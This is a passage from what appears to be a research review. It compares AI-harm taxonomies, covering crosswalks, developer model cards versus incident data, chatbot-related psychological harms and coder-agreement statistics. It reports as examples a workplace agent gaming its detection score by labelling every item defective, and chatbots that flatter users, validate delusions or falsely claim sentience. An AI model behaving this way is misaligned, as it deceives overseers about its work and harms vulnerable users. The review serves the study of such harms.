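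The samples also leave out many of the same people. Rowe and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The survey had slightly more women than men, but it was limited to English speakers in the United States, and about three-quarters of participants were 35 or younger. In the Human Line Project's reports, 68.6% of the people were from North America. All three methods could therefore miss a harm to older people in India and still agree.

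Online communities can also distort the balance between categories. Reddit has busy forums for delivery drivers, where complaints about pay algorithms are common. The taxonomy has 34,023 posts about the management of gig workers and only 5,546 about discrimination by race, sex or age. This sixfold difference may not reflect how common the harms are, because drivers can see their pay fall, while people whom an algorithm rejects over their race may never find out why.

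Even people who notice a harm may be wrong about its cause. One Reddit user spent nearly an hour recording answers for a job application and was rejected within five minutes of submitting them. They concluded that an AI had analysed their expressions and tone of voice. They may be right, but a simple rule about qualifications could have produced the same rejection. The pipeline would count the post under automated hiring bias in either case.

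The problem is even harder with mental health, because people often turn to a chatbot when they are already unwell. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 32.4% of the reports mention a previous mental illness, and only the first-hand form asked about it. The clinicians could not verify any diagnosis and say their data can't establish cause. The first-hand form also asked whether users had kept screenshots or other records. Comparing those records with the reports would show whether the chatbot said what users remember, but not whether they would have become ill without it.

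## Direct comparisons between taxonomies and between sources

Researchers have compared taxonomies directly in three main ways. They test topic agreement by counting how much of a merged list each taxonomy covers or by building crosswalks between taxonomies. They test proportion agreement by applying one set of categories to several sources and comparing each category's share. Boundary agreement is the hardest to test because someone has to sort the same cases under two taxonomies. Two teams have done this, though neither set out to measure boundary agreement.

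### Counting coverage of a merged list

The MIT AI Risk Repository makes coverage easy to count because its team coded its documents against the same list of subdomains. In the 2024 version, which had 23 subdomains, the average document mentioned 34% of them and the most comprehensive mentioned 70%. In the March 2026 version, which has 24, Slattery and colleagues report that the average document mentions 8 (33%). The most comprehensive, Gipiškis (2024), mentions 20 (83%). Only 13 of the 72 documents that the team could code mention more than half.

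A document can score low because its subject is narrow, so these figures aren't necessarily evidence of widespread disagreement. Hammond's report covers only one of the 24 subdomains because it is about multi-agent risks, but Hammond doesn't deny that AI systems can discriminate or leak private data. The count doesn't show whether an author considered a harm and rejected it or never discussed it.

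The basis of classification also affects the score. The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues leaves out causes and has no entries in the MIT domain for system failures, which contains six of the 24 subdomains. It still covers 13 subdomains (54%), well above average, but would probably score higher if the merged list contained only consequences.

The level of detail affects measured coverage even more. The average document covers 67% of the seven domains, about twice the share of subdomains it covers. NIST's 2024 document, for example, covers all seven domains but only 10 subdomains (42%).

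A document's score can also change without any edit to the document. The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which the MIT team used as its starting point, covers 13 subdomains. Adding multi-agent risks to the merged list raised the total from 23 subdomains to 24, which lowered the taxonomy's score from 57% to 54%.

The MIT team's rule of one subdomain per entry probably lowers scores too. If a document has only one entry on AI-generated disinformation, that entry can count towards misinformation or malicious use, but not both.

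The counts provide little evidence that taxonomies based on incidents are narrower than the rest. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues' taxonomy covers 15 subdomains, while Stanley and Lettie's, which is limited to chatbots, covers six. But Li and colleagues took part of their codebook from expert lists, so their count doesn't show what incidents alone would have produced.

Average coverage also doesn't measure whether two documents mention the same harms. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks and colleagues and *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* by Sun and colleagues, both from 2023, each cover six subdomains but have none in common. Hendrycks and colleagues cover topics including weapons, concentrated power and AI that pursues its own goals, while Sun and colleagues cover topics including discrimination, toxic content and privacy. Comparing the subdomains in pairs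 of documents is a better test of topic agreement than comparing their totals.

### A crosswalk for workplace risks

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, built a taxonomy of the risks that AI agents create at work. They had a language model write 8,356 short risk scenarios based on descriptions of 2,078 job tasks, and added 233 real incidents and failures. They then extended the taxonomy by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues until it covered all of these cases. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

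The team compared each of the 15 categories with ten existing classifications, including the MIT list. They recorded a full match if a classification had a category that directly represented theirs, a partial match if it covered only part of theirs, and no match if it didn't cover the risk.

| Workplace category | Full matches out of ten |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 9 |
| Physical risks | 7 |
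| Societal functioning risks | 7 |
| Psychological and social risks | 6 |
| Erroneous actions | 2 |
| Manipulative behaviour | 2 |
| Operational failures | 0 |
| Strategic failures | 0 |

Eight of the ten classifications had no match of any kind for operational failures, and seven had none for strategic failures. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that older lists were not designed for the risks agents pose to organisations.

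This is probably true of the categories, but the older lists may still cover the cases. One of the team's examples is a quality-control agent that labels every item defective to maximise its detection score, which halts production. Someone using the MIT list could file this under lack of capability or robustness, or under AI that pursues its own goals. Both categories describe the behaviour that caused the problem, though the list has none for the consequence to the business.

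Even a full match depends on who codes the document. The MIT team coded no risks of discrimination or toxicity in three of the ten classifications: Hammond's report, a paper by Critch and Russell, and a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. La Malfa and colleagues found discrimination fully covered in all but one of the ten, so the two teams must disagree about at least two of these three documents. The MIT team's one-subdomain rule may explain this, since discrimination discussed under another heading may not be counted.

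### Five kinds of match

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, uses more precise labels in its crosswalk. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, map the company's 70 subcategories to 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. They take their five labels from SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies:

- exact: the two categories are interchangeable
- close: they are similar enough to be interchangeable for some purposes
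- broad: the other category covers more
- narrow: the other category covers less
- related: the two are associated, but neither contains the other

Eticas's auditors did the matching by hand, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the results as tentative. The company also has a commercial reason to show that its taxonomy fits the rules its clients must follow.

The published summary table simplifies the labels by marking exact and close matches as strong and giving broad, narrow and related matches a single weaker mark. It has one cell for each pairing of the eight main categories with the 18 frameworks, and each cell shows only the best match among that category's subcategories. Of the 144 cells, 73 show a strong match, 9 show a weaker one and 62 are empty.

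The weaker mark can represent very different degrees of overlap. Suppose an Eticas category contains ten cases. If the match is broad, the other category might contain all ten and 20 more. If it is narrow, the other category might contain only three of the ten. If it is related, the other category might contain three of the ten and 20 others, or none of the ten. A team that had tested for everything in the other category would have covered all ten cases under the broad match but possibly none under the related match.

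A strong match in the summary table can also hide differences in where taxonomies draw category boundaries. The table shows a strong match between the Eticas and MIT taxonomies on bias, but they divide the topic differently. One Eticas subcategory, which covers systematically worse outcomes for protected groups, closely matches two MIT subdomains, one for unfair discrimination and another for unequal performance across groups. The Eticas taxonomy groups a hiring tool that rejects women with a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with some accents, while the MIT list would probably separate them.

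Showing the best match causes a similar problem. Privacy has a strong match with the European Union's AI Act, but the match covers leaks of personal data only narrowly, because it refers to a provision on attacks against confidentiality. If a chatbot told one customer another customer's address without any attack, the leak would belong in the Eticas category but arguably fall outside that provision.

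Some of the individual labels are questionable too. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the AI Act's ban on social scoring as narrower than its general rules on bias, yet they label the ban a close match for worse outcomes in protected groups. They give the same label to an international standard's requirement to carry out an impact assessment, which is a task rather than a harm. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) criticizes this kind of mapping more broadly, arguing that most crosswalks don't adequately account for differences in legal status, in who the rules govern and in what counts as a risk. It argues that these differences determine when a match "silently fails".

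The table's empty cells also need checking. The table shows no match in the MIT list for the Eticas category for agentic AI. This looks like an oversight, because the category includes coordination and cascading failures among agents, and the MIT list has a subdomain for multi-agent risks. The empty cell for governance is easier to defend. Both lists use the word, but Eticas means a company's internal accountability and record-keeping, while the MIT subdomain is mainly about regulation that can't keep up with AI.

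The direction of a crosswalk also limits which gaps it can reveal. If builders start from their own categories, as La Malfa and colleagues did, a harm they forgot will never appear as a row. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make this point and add a check in the other direction, looking in their taxonomy for each of the 12 risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI. They find that it covers seven directly and four partially but omits intellectual property. The check of the Reddit taxonomy against the MIT list also ran in this more demanding direction.

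### Developers, researchers and incidents under one scheme

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao and colleagues applied the seven MIT domains to three sources. The first was a set of model cards, which developers write to describe their models, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. GPT-4o extracted each risk mentioned in a card and assigned it to a domain. The second was 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which GPT-4o also classified. The third, used for researchers' views, was the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, which human coders had already labeled.

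| MIT domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, including system failures | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
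| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The combined figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the other five domains. In the larger March 2026 version of the repository, discrimination accounts for 14% of entries and system failures for 26%, which also add up to 40%.

The three sources agree poorly on proportions. Discrimination and system failures make up 81% of what developers mention but 51% of incidents. The share researchers give to socioeconomic and environmental harm is more than four times its share of incidents, while developers hardly mention such harm. All three sources use the same categories, so differences between taxonomies can't explain the gaps, but the comparison also can't test whether taxonomies agree on category boundaries.

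We would expect some of these gaps, given each source's position. Developers can measure a model's errors before release but may never see how other people use it. Incident databases tend to miss slow economic changes, and Rao and colleagues describe researchers' attention to such changes as forward-looking, not misplaced.

They are more critical of how developers and researchers treat malicious use and misinformation, which they call "blind spots". The case against developers on malicious use is fairly strong, since it makes up 4% of their mentions and 22% of incidents. For researchers, the gap is only five percentage points, and news coverage may account for some of it.

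### Mentions, events and copied warnings

The three columns also count different things. The developer column counts warnings on model cards, the researcher column counts risk categories in documents, and the incident column counts events. A developer may reasonably devote more space to a rare but severe failure than to a common but trivial one, so the shares of its warnings might not match those of later incidents even if it predicted the incidents perfectly.

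Copying makes the developers' column harder to interpret. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 52,983 had only the unfilled template, and some others only pointed to another card. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Removing copies and near-copies left 2,863 distinct risks, so each appeared about 13 times on average. The team suggests that many developers adapt an existing model and reuse its risk section. One developer's warning can therefore be counted many times, even if no other developer considered it.

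Rao and colleagues kept duplicates for this comparison, reasoning that risks and harms also recur across research papers and news reports. This reasoning holds for the MIT repository but not for the AI Incident Database, where editors had already grouped 4,406 reports into the 869 incidents.

It is unclear how much copying affected the shares. The paper reports the same shares for distinct risks as for all mentions, with discrimination at 44% and system failures at 37%. Either the copies barely changed the shares, or the team used one set of figures for both.

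The classifier is another source of error, because GPT-4o labelled the incidents while humans labelled the researchers' risks. When the team tested GPT-4o on the MIT repository, it chose the same domain as the human coders 83% of the time. Judged by the coders' labels, its most common mistake was choosing malicious use, which it did for 32 risks, or about 3% of the repository. If it also overused that category for the incidents, this could explain part of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents. Any malicious-use incidents it assigned to other domains would offset some of the effect.

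However, many of these errors are debatable. One entry covers the risk that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The human coder filed it under discrimination and the model under misinformation, and both choices are reasonable. The disagreement arises because each item can have only one domain. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, also uses domains based on the MIT list but allows several per incident.

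Short descriptions make risks even harder to classify. One developer's card for a text-to-video model lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". This could lead to fraud, political disinformation or fake sexual images, and the card doesn't specify which the developer had in mind. The harm is much clearer in an incident report about a deepfake scam.

The results also depend on the date. Rao and colleagues found that misinformation's share in their 2024 collection was about a third of its share in a 2022 collection. If it was 10% in 2024, it was around 30% in 2022, far above its 13% share of incidents. Someone comparing the 2022 cards with incidents might have concluded that developers worried too much about misinformation. The 2022 collection was small, with 474 distinct mentions from 322 cards, but the change is large enough to make any general claim about developers' blind spots risky.

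### The same cases under different taxonomies

Rao and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the developers' risks using a Google DeepMind taxonomy that has six categories, none of them for system failures. GPT-4o had to assign every risk to one of the six. It put over 62% of the risks under "representation and toxicity", including some that didn't clearly fit any category, such as technical limitations. The nearest MIT domain had received 44%.

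The developers' words were the same in both cases, so the difference of about 18 percentage points came from how they were categorized. That difference is about as large as the 17-point gap between developers and incidents on discrimination in the main comparison. Someone who saw only the DeepMind version could easily conclude that developers worry about little except bias and offensive content, although many of them warned that their models make mistakes.

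La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers from software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance to classify scenarios under three taxonomies: the workplace taxonomy, the MIT list, and the taxonomy by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues. Each worker classified five scenarios under all three, in random order and without seeing the taxonomies' names, which produced 130 classifications per taxonomy. Workers could also answer that no category fitted well.

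A suitable MIT category was found 96.9% of the time, so topic coverage was nearly complete. But 52% of the classifications went into a single domain, system failures. A family doctor who took part described a scenario in which an agent prescribes the wrong medication. In the doctor's view, the workplace taxonomy captured the danger to the patient, Li and colleagues' taxonomy focused more on data and privacy, and the MIT list emphasised the technical failure.

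The comparison probably favours the workplace taxonomy. The test scenarios were new, but many came from the same kind of generated material that the team had used to build the taxonomy. Nearly a third of that material concerned agents' mistakes, which fit the MIT domain for failures. The 52% figure is also for the seven broad MIT domains, and the subdomains might have separated some of the cases.

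Even so, this is the right kind of data for testing boundary agreement, because the same person sorted each scenario under all three taxonomies. La Malfa and colleagues mainly compared how easy the taxonomies were to use, but they could also use the same labels to calculate an adjusted Rand index for each pair of taxonomies.

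## Psychological harm from chatbots as described by each method

Researchers have used nearly every method of building a taxonomy to classify the psychological harm that chatbots can cause. They have drawn lists of harms from clinicians, chat logs, a survey, report forms and news stories about individual cases. Comparing these lists shows how much the categories change with the method.

### Eighteen reported cases and six conditions

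In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) set out to test chatbots for failures that had already hurt people. They chose six conditions for which they could find documented cases: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They collected three cases of each, mostly from news coverage, and used GPT-5 to label what the chatbot did and what happened to the user. Because every condition has three cases, the collection can't show which condition is most common.

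Some cases appear in more than one category. A 35-year-old man in Florida, who believed that OpenAI had killed his chatbot companion, appears under both addiction and homicide. A 21-year-old who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow appears under both homicide and psychosis. The 18 entries therefore cover at most 16 separate cases. Three more entries, under addiction, depression and homicide, may all describe one teenage boy whose family sued over a chatbot's messages.

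None of the three homicide entries involves a user who killed anyone. The only user in the collection who did was a former technology executive who killed his mother and then himself, and his case is listed under suicide. Five users in all died by suicide, but one is listed under depression and another under psychosis. The three anorexia entries have no identified patient. Two concern chatbots that gave dangerous diet advice, and in the third, researchers posed as teenagers to see what ChatGPT would tell them.

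These aren't necessarily mistakes, since one person can be delusional, dependent on a chatbot and violent. But the team allowed only one condition per entry, so a case with several conditions had to be entered more than once or recorded without some of them.

The team then built a second set of categories from simulations. GPT-5 wrote 2,160 variations on the cases by changing the user's age, gender, income and circumstances. It also wrote the user's messages, which grew more alarming in stages taken from clinical research. Four models replied, and a smaller OpenAI model classified 37% of the replies as making the situation worse. An algorithm grouped these 51,693 replies by similarity into 15 failure patterns in four categories: escalating aggression, minimizing distress, unhelpful kinds of support, and enabling eating disorders.

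The 15 patterns describe how four models answered invented users, not what happened in the reported cases. They also partly reproduce the six conditions that the team started with. The algorithm compared each reply together with the message it answered, so replies to users with anorexia would tend to be grouped together whatever the chatbot did wrong. Anorexia scenarios produced 94% of the replies in the eating disorder category, and homicide scenarios produced 87% of those in the aggression category. A language model named the patterns and gave three of them the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress".

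*Lost in Delusion* (2026) also draws on real cases, using 40 published sources to create test users who each have one of three kinds of delusion: that the chatbot is sentient, that the user has a divine mission, or "emotional dependence", a delusional romantic attachment to the chatbot. It therefore treats dependence as a type of delusion, whereas Archiwaranguprok and colleagues separate addiction from psychosis. One test user believes she doesn't need food because the AI fills her up emotionally. Under Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' six conditions, she could be classified as a case of anorexia, addiction or psychosis.

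The chat logs that Moore and colleagues coded give some support for treating attachment and delusion as separate. Just after users declared romantic interest in the chatbot, they expressed delusions less than half as often as usual. The team also noticed two groups of users, one that mostly invented fantastical technologies with a chatbot friend and one that mostly had romances with the chatbot. With only 19 users, this evidence is at most suggestive.

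### Seven harms in five taxonomies

The table below compares seven harms across five taxonomies. It uses Steenstra and Bickmore's list for AI therapists for the clinical experts, and the six conditions and their definitions for the media cases. For coded conversations, it gives the closest category from either Moore and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues, who coded the Replika screenshots. The table omits the lists that Nguyen and colleagues applied to donated chats because they came from published papers. The last two columns use the survey by Chandra and colleagues and the variables that clinicians coded for *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*.

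"Own" means the harm has its own category. "Part" means a broader or neighbouring category would cover at least some cases of the harm. "Absent" means no category name or definition covers the harm.

| Harm | Clinical experts | Media cases | Coded conversations | Lived-experience survey | Report forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion | Part (severe decompensation) | Own (psychosis) | Own (endorses delusion) | Part (reinforcement of false beliefs) | Own (delusions) |
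| Self-harm | Part (danger to the patient) | Own (suicide) | Own (self-harm and suicide) | Part (physiological harm) | Own (self-harm) |
| Dependence | Part (damage to the relationship with the therapist) | Own (addiction) | Absent | Own (over-reliance) | Own (addiction) |
| Isolation | Absent | Part (early psychosis) | Own (expresses isolation) | Own (social withdrawal) | Own (isolation) |
| Damage to relationships with other people | Absent | Part (addiction) | Absent | Own (friction in human relationships) | Own (relationship breakdown) |
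| Chatbot's false claims of sentience | Absent | Absent | Own (misrepresents sentience) | Part (human-like responses) | Part (beliefs validated) |
| Material loss | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Own (job loss, financial loss) |

Only delusion and self-harm are covered by all five taxonomies, so agreement on topics is weak. Material loss is covered by just one. The report forms list six of the harms as separate categories, more than any other taxonomy, but the choice of rows favours them. The survey has categories for existential crisis and the feeling of being watched, and adding rows for those would make the forms look much less complete.

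No entry in the clinical experts' column is marked "own", partly because Steenstra and Bickmore wrote for a narrower setting. They wanted to monitor how a patient is doing in therapy, where a general category such as danger to the patient may be enough to trigger a response.

Some of the category names are misleading because similar names cover different harms. "Relationship", for example, can mean at least three things. Steenstra and Bickmore mean the bond between the patient and the AI therapist. Zhang and colleagues use "relational transgression" for a chatbot's bad behaviour towards the user, such as claiming to have cheated on them. In the survey and the report forms, the category covers damage to the user's relationships with family, friends and partners. Matching these categories by name alone would overstate the agreement between the taxonomies.

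Dependence is also not as clearly absent from the coded conversations as it seems. Moore and colleagues coded expressions of love and friendship for the chatbot, but a user can express either without having trouble stopping using it. They studied heavy use by counting how many messages followed, so heavy use appears in their results but is not one of their categories.

### Three sources connected by the Human Line Project

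The table compares different people as well as different methods. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two studies that both drew on the Human Line Project, a support group. The group passed on some of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, and its website hosted the forms used for *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. Both teams collected material between late summer 2025 and early 2026.

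The control is far from perfect. Nobody knows how many people are in both datasets, because the project removed names and other identifiers before sharing its data. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, while the clinicians found clear delusions in only 102 of the 185 reports, so comparing the 19 log users with those 102 is fairer.

The two sources report belief in AI sentience at almost the same rate. Moore and colleagues list it as a main theme for 9 of their 19 users (47%), and the clinicians found it in 47 of the 102 reports (46%). The closeness is probably partly luck. Even if the 19 users were a random sample, which they weren't, a result of 9 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 71%.

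Counting every user who treated the chatbot as sentient in at least one message would give 100%, since all 19 users in the same logs did so. The lower figure is the better comparison because someone filling in a form is more likely to mention a lasting belief than a passing remark.

The sources differ much more on supposed scientific discoveries. Pseudoscientific theories were a main theme for 9 of the 19 log users but appeared in only 16 of the 102 reports (16%). One log user thought they had invented a way to see into the future. A theory that fills hundreds of pages of chat may be left out of a short form. The samples may also differ, because some of the log users had already featured in news stories, and a person who thinks they have discovered new mathematics is newsworthy.

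The methods differ most on life outcomes. A third of the 185 reports describe the breakdown of a relationship, and a sixth describe a lost job. Moore and colleagues wrote a short summary of what went wrong for each of their 19 users, and none of the summaries mentions a lost job, lost money or a broken relationship with another person. Yet they write in their conclusion that some participants' delusions badly damaged their relationships and careers, so they knew about these losses but had no code for them.

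### What the same people said in interviews

Interviews provide a better comparison because many of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed had also shared their chat logs. The team reports on its first nine participants, whom it interviewed for 60 to 90 minutes each. Moore and colleagues say these accounts corroborate the logs.

The themes match the chat-log codes well on what happened in the conversation, and the report forms better on what happened outside it.

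| Interview theme | Nearest chat-log code | Nearest report-form variable |
|---|---|---|
| Developing grand theories with a chatbot that praises them | Chatbot ascribes grand significance | Novel scientific theories |
| Belief that the AI is sentient | User misconstrues sentience | Belief in AI consciousness |
| Romantic attachment | User expresses romantic interest | Romantic attachment to AI |
| Seeing oneself as a saviour | Chatbot ascribes grand significance | Messianic mission |
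| Rejecting the concerns of family and others | Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | Loss of insight |
| Acting on the belief, such as by seeking a patent | None | None |
| Lost sleep, lost money, strained relationships | None | Loss of sleep, financial loss, relationship breakdown |

Even when all three have an entry for the same event, they may describe different sides of it. For example, when relatives raised doubts, the interviewees described rejecting the doubts, the log coders recorded the chatbot explaining evidence away, and the clinicians recorded a lack of insight.

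Neither list has a close equivalent for acting on a belief, although two of the 19 summaries mention users who wanted to report their discoveries to authorities. Acting on a belief may deserve its own category because that is when a private belief begins to cost money or involve other people.

Interview participants often began by using chatbots for practical tasks and later moved on to emotional support or intense collaboration. A relative may notice only the later stage.

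"Corroborate" here means only that people's memories fit their own logs, not that an independent team arrived at the same categories. Moore and one of his co-authors also worked on the interview study and would have known what the logs contained. The interviewees had also come to see their experience as a delusional spiral. Yang and colleagues quote one who now says "I was just wrong". People who still hold their beliefs would be unlikely to volunteer, and one of the 19 log users had died.

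### One chain with three links

The comparison suggests that the methods mostly describe different parts of one process, so their categories can differ without conflicting. A chatbot behaves in some way, the user's beliefs or feelings change, and something then happens in the user's life. In Jacob Irwin's case, someone coding the log would record ChatGPT's affirming messages, a clinician would record the manic episodes, and a relative could report the job loss on a form.

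A rough count of categories supports this reading. The count excludes the survey's 15 user contexts and the forms' questions about background and reasons for use.

| Source | Chatbot behaviour | User's beliefs, feelings and symptoms | Events in the user's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-log codes | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Survey categories | 19 | 18 | 3 |
| Report-form variables | 3 | 23 | 15 |

Several of the teams built some version of the chain from chatbot behaviour to harm into their work. Zhang and colleagues present chatbot behaviours as leading to emotional or physical harm, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues pair each chatbot action with an outcome, and Chandra and colleagues list behaviours and impacts separately. These designs show that the researchers found it natural to think this way, but they are not evidence that a given behaviour causes a given outcome.

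The chain also doesn't let anyone translate one list into another. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with short stories composed from survey answers. In two of them, a chatbot makes a harmful suggestion. John loses trust in it, while Leah, who is struggling with her body image, suffers physical harm. In another two, the chatbot refuses to help Jane and talks Raj out of his own sense of reality, but both end up feeling that it has ignored who they are. If one behaviour can have several outcomes and several behaviours can have the same outcome, grouping cases by behaviour will give different groups from grouping them by outcome. Boundary agreement between the two kinds of list could therefore be poor even if coders made no mistakes.

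### Harms that fit the chain badly

The chain explains well why a chatbot's false claims of sentience have their own category only where researchers read the conversations. It also explains why damage to relationships appears in the survey and the forms but not in the chat-log codes. Several other rows are harder to explain.

Isolation can contribute to harm or result from it. Chandra and colleagues treat a lack of social connections as a context that makes harm more likely, and social withdrawal as a harm that follows. The chat-log code covers any user who says they feel alone, whether the feeling began before or after they used the chatbot. In the report forms, isolation is an outcome, but companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot (20% of reports), so some of these people may already have been lonely. The table marks isolation as "own" in all three columns, but this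 label may cover both causes and consequences.

Users can also influence the chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how user and chatbot can amplify false beliefs in each other. A loop would describe this better than a one-way chain, though the lists could still differ because each covers a different part of the loop.

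The gaps in the survey come from its definition of harm, not from a chain or a loop. Chandra and colleagues defined harm as damage to mental or emotional well-being, so the survey has no category for material loss, even though people usually know when they have lost a job or money and should find it easy to report. News stories also report lost jobs, as Irwin's case shows, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had decided to sort their cases by clinical condition, which excluded material loss too.

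The survey has no category for delusion, although it was designed to record changes in the user's state of mind. The closest category is the reinforcement of false beliefs, and its examples are mostly biases about relationships and cultures. One reason may be that delusional users don't recognise their delusions, but the survey's timing probably matters too. It ran from July to September 2024. In the reports to the Human Line Project that give a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025, around and after when OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The same survey a year later might well have produced a category for delusion.

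The survey does include one case that is almost the reverse of a validated delusion. A participant who heard noises at home asked a chatbot about them, and it suggested a link to their past schizophrenia, which made them distrust their own senses. In one of the media cases, a chatbot told a woman with schizophrenia that her diagnosis was wrong, and she relapsed. A safety team that tested only whether a chatbot agrees with delusions would catch the failure in the media case but miss the one in the survey.

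The methods disagree about whether refusals and referrals are harmful. A referral to a suicide hotline alienated one survey participant, but Moore and colleagues would probably code the same reply as discouraging self-harm, which they describe as appropriate. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues told their judging model to count referrals to crisis resources as an improvement. They did find bare refusals ("I can't help with that") harmful, and these make up a failure pattern of 810 replies, nearly all from Meta's Llama model. But their method would not flag a polite referral that the user finds useless or humiliating.

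The studies conflict in a similar way over empathy. People with experience of mental health problems told Chandra and colleagues that a chatbot should first validate a distressed user's feelings, and the survey lists emotional insensitivity as a harmful behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues have a failure pattern for too much emotional validation, which contains 2,104 replies. Both can be right if a chatbot should accept the feeling but not the belief behind it, and Moore and colleagues use separate codes for acknowledging a user's pain and encouraging self-harm. But accepting a feeling and accepting a belief are hard to tell apart in a single reply, and the simulations had no real users who could say whether a reply had helped.

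## Disagreement between coders and between disciplines

Two people using the same codebook can also disagree about what a reply shows. This limits how much agreement we should expect between taxonomies.

### How well coders agree

Three of the studies of chat logs, report forms and Reddit posts include figures on coder agreement.

| Source | Who judged what | Raw agreement | Agreement allowing for chance |
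|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Three people, whether a code fits a message | 73.8% (all three agree) | Fleiss' kappa 0.613 |
| Moore and colleagues | A language model against the human majority | 77.9% | Cohen's kappa 0.566 |
| *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* | Two clinicians, delusions | 70.8% | Cohen's kappa 0.52 |
| *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* | Two clinicians, harm to others | 93.5% | Cohen's kappa 0.27 |
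| *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* | Two clinicians, death by suicide | 100% | Cohen's kappa 1.00 |
| Rowe and colleagues | Two people, whether a model's labels fit a post | 71.7% | Gwet's AC1 0.645 |

The figures for harm to others look contradictory because the harm is so rare that the clinicians would have agreed on about 91% of reports by chance. They disagreed about 12 of the 185 reports, and after a third clinician settled the disputes, only five of the 185 counted as describing harm to others. Some of the 12 disagreements may have been minor, since the options included both "not mentioned" and "explicitly absent". Only four reports describe a death by suicide, so the perfect score for that category also depends on very few cases.

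Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more coders. It compares how often pairs of coders agree with how often they would agree if everyone assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. One code that Moore and colleagues tested covers a chatbot explaining away evidence. All three coders said no to 16 of the 20 test messages. Only one coder said yes to each of the other four, so one pair out of three agreed on each, and no two coders recognised the same example. Pairs therefore agreed (16 + 4 × 1/3) / 20 = 86.7% of the time. But only 4 of the 60 answers were yes, so random answers would have matched 87.6% of the time, and kappa is about -0.07.

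When most answers fall into one category, Cohen's kappa is lower than Gwet's AC1 because its estimate of chance agreement is higher. Two of the Reddit researchers checked whether all, some or none of the model's labels for a post were correct, and they agreed on 43 of 60 posts. Kappa for these answers is only 0.309, less than half the AC1 score. If there are two possible answers and both coders say yes 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% under kappa and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% under AC1. For the Reddit posts, it is about 59% under kappa and 20% under AC1.

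Rowe and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can fall towards zero when one answer dominates. That objection is fair, but the low kappa still means the test gives little evidence that the two researchers would spot the same mistakes. They also had an easier task than the other coders, because they were checking labels that a model had already chosen.

The same team agreed much more closely on its crosswalk to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Two researchers independently gave the same answer for 21 of the 24 subdomains (kappa 0.79). Coders seem to agree more easily on whether a taxonomy covers a topic than on which category a post belongs in.

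These results provide a baseline for comparing taxonomies. The clinicians shared one definition of delusion and agreed on 71% of reports. If a second team's delusion category matched theirs on 71% of the same reports, the two taxonomies would agree about as well as clinicians using the same definition. The baseline may be lower for coders who are new to a codebook, since everyone who coded messages for Moore and colleagues was a co-author and already knew theirs.

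### Which harms coders recognise

Agreement varies much more between individual harms than the averages suggest.

| What coders looked for | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | Report forms | 1.00 |
| User says they feel alone | Chat logs | 0.93 |
| Self-harm | Report forms | 0.92 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | Chat logs | 0.86 |
| Admission to hospital | Report forms | 0.74 |
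| Chatbot endorses a delusion | Chat logs | 0.60 |
| Delusions | Report forms | 0.52 |
| First episode of a new mental illness | Report forms | 0.35 |
| Recovery | Report forms | 0.35 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | Chat logs | 0.17 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | Chat logs | 0.11 |

The chat-log figures are rough because each is based on 20 messages, but they show a pattern. Coders agree most on events, such as a hospital admission, and on things a user says outright. They agree less when they have to judge how sincere a belief is, compare someone's health before and after, or decide where ordinary praise turns into grandeur.

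Delusion illustrates the difficulty of judging sincerity. The clinicians suggest that short accounts written afterwards didn't always show how firmly the person held the belief or whether the person had tested it against reality. The chat-log coders had the person's own words but still had to separate genuine belief from jokes, metaphor and fiction. Both groups reached only moderate agreement, despite having very different material.

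Coders also confuse neighbouring categories. In one log, the chatbot begged a distressed user to put down a knife. One of the three coders recorded this as discouraging violence towards others, although the team later concluded it was about self-harm. Kappa was 0.93 for discouraging self-harm but only 0.33 for discouraging violence.

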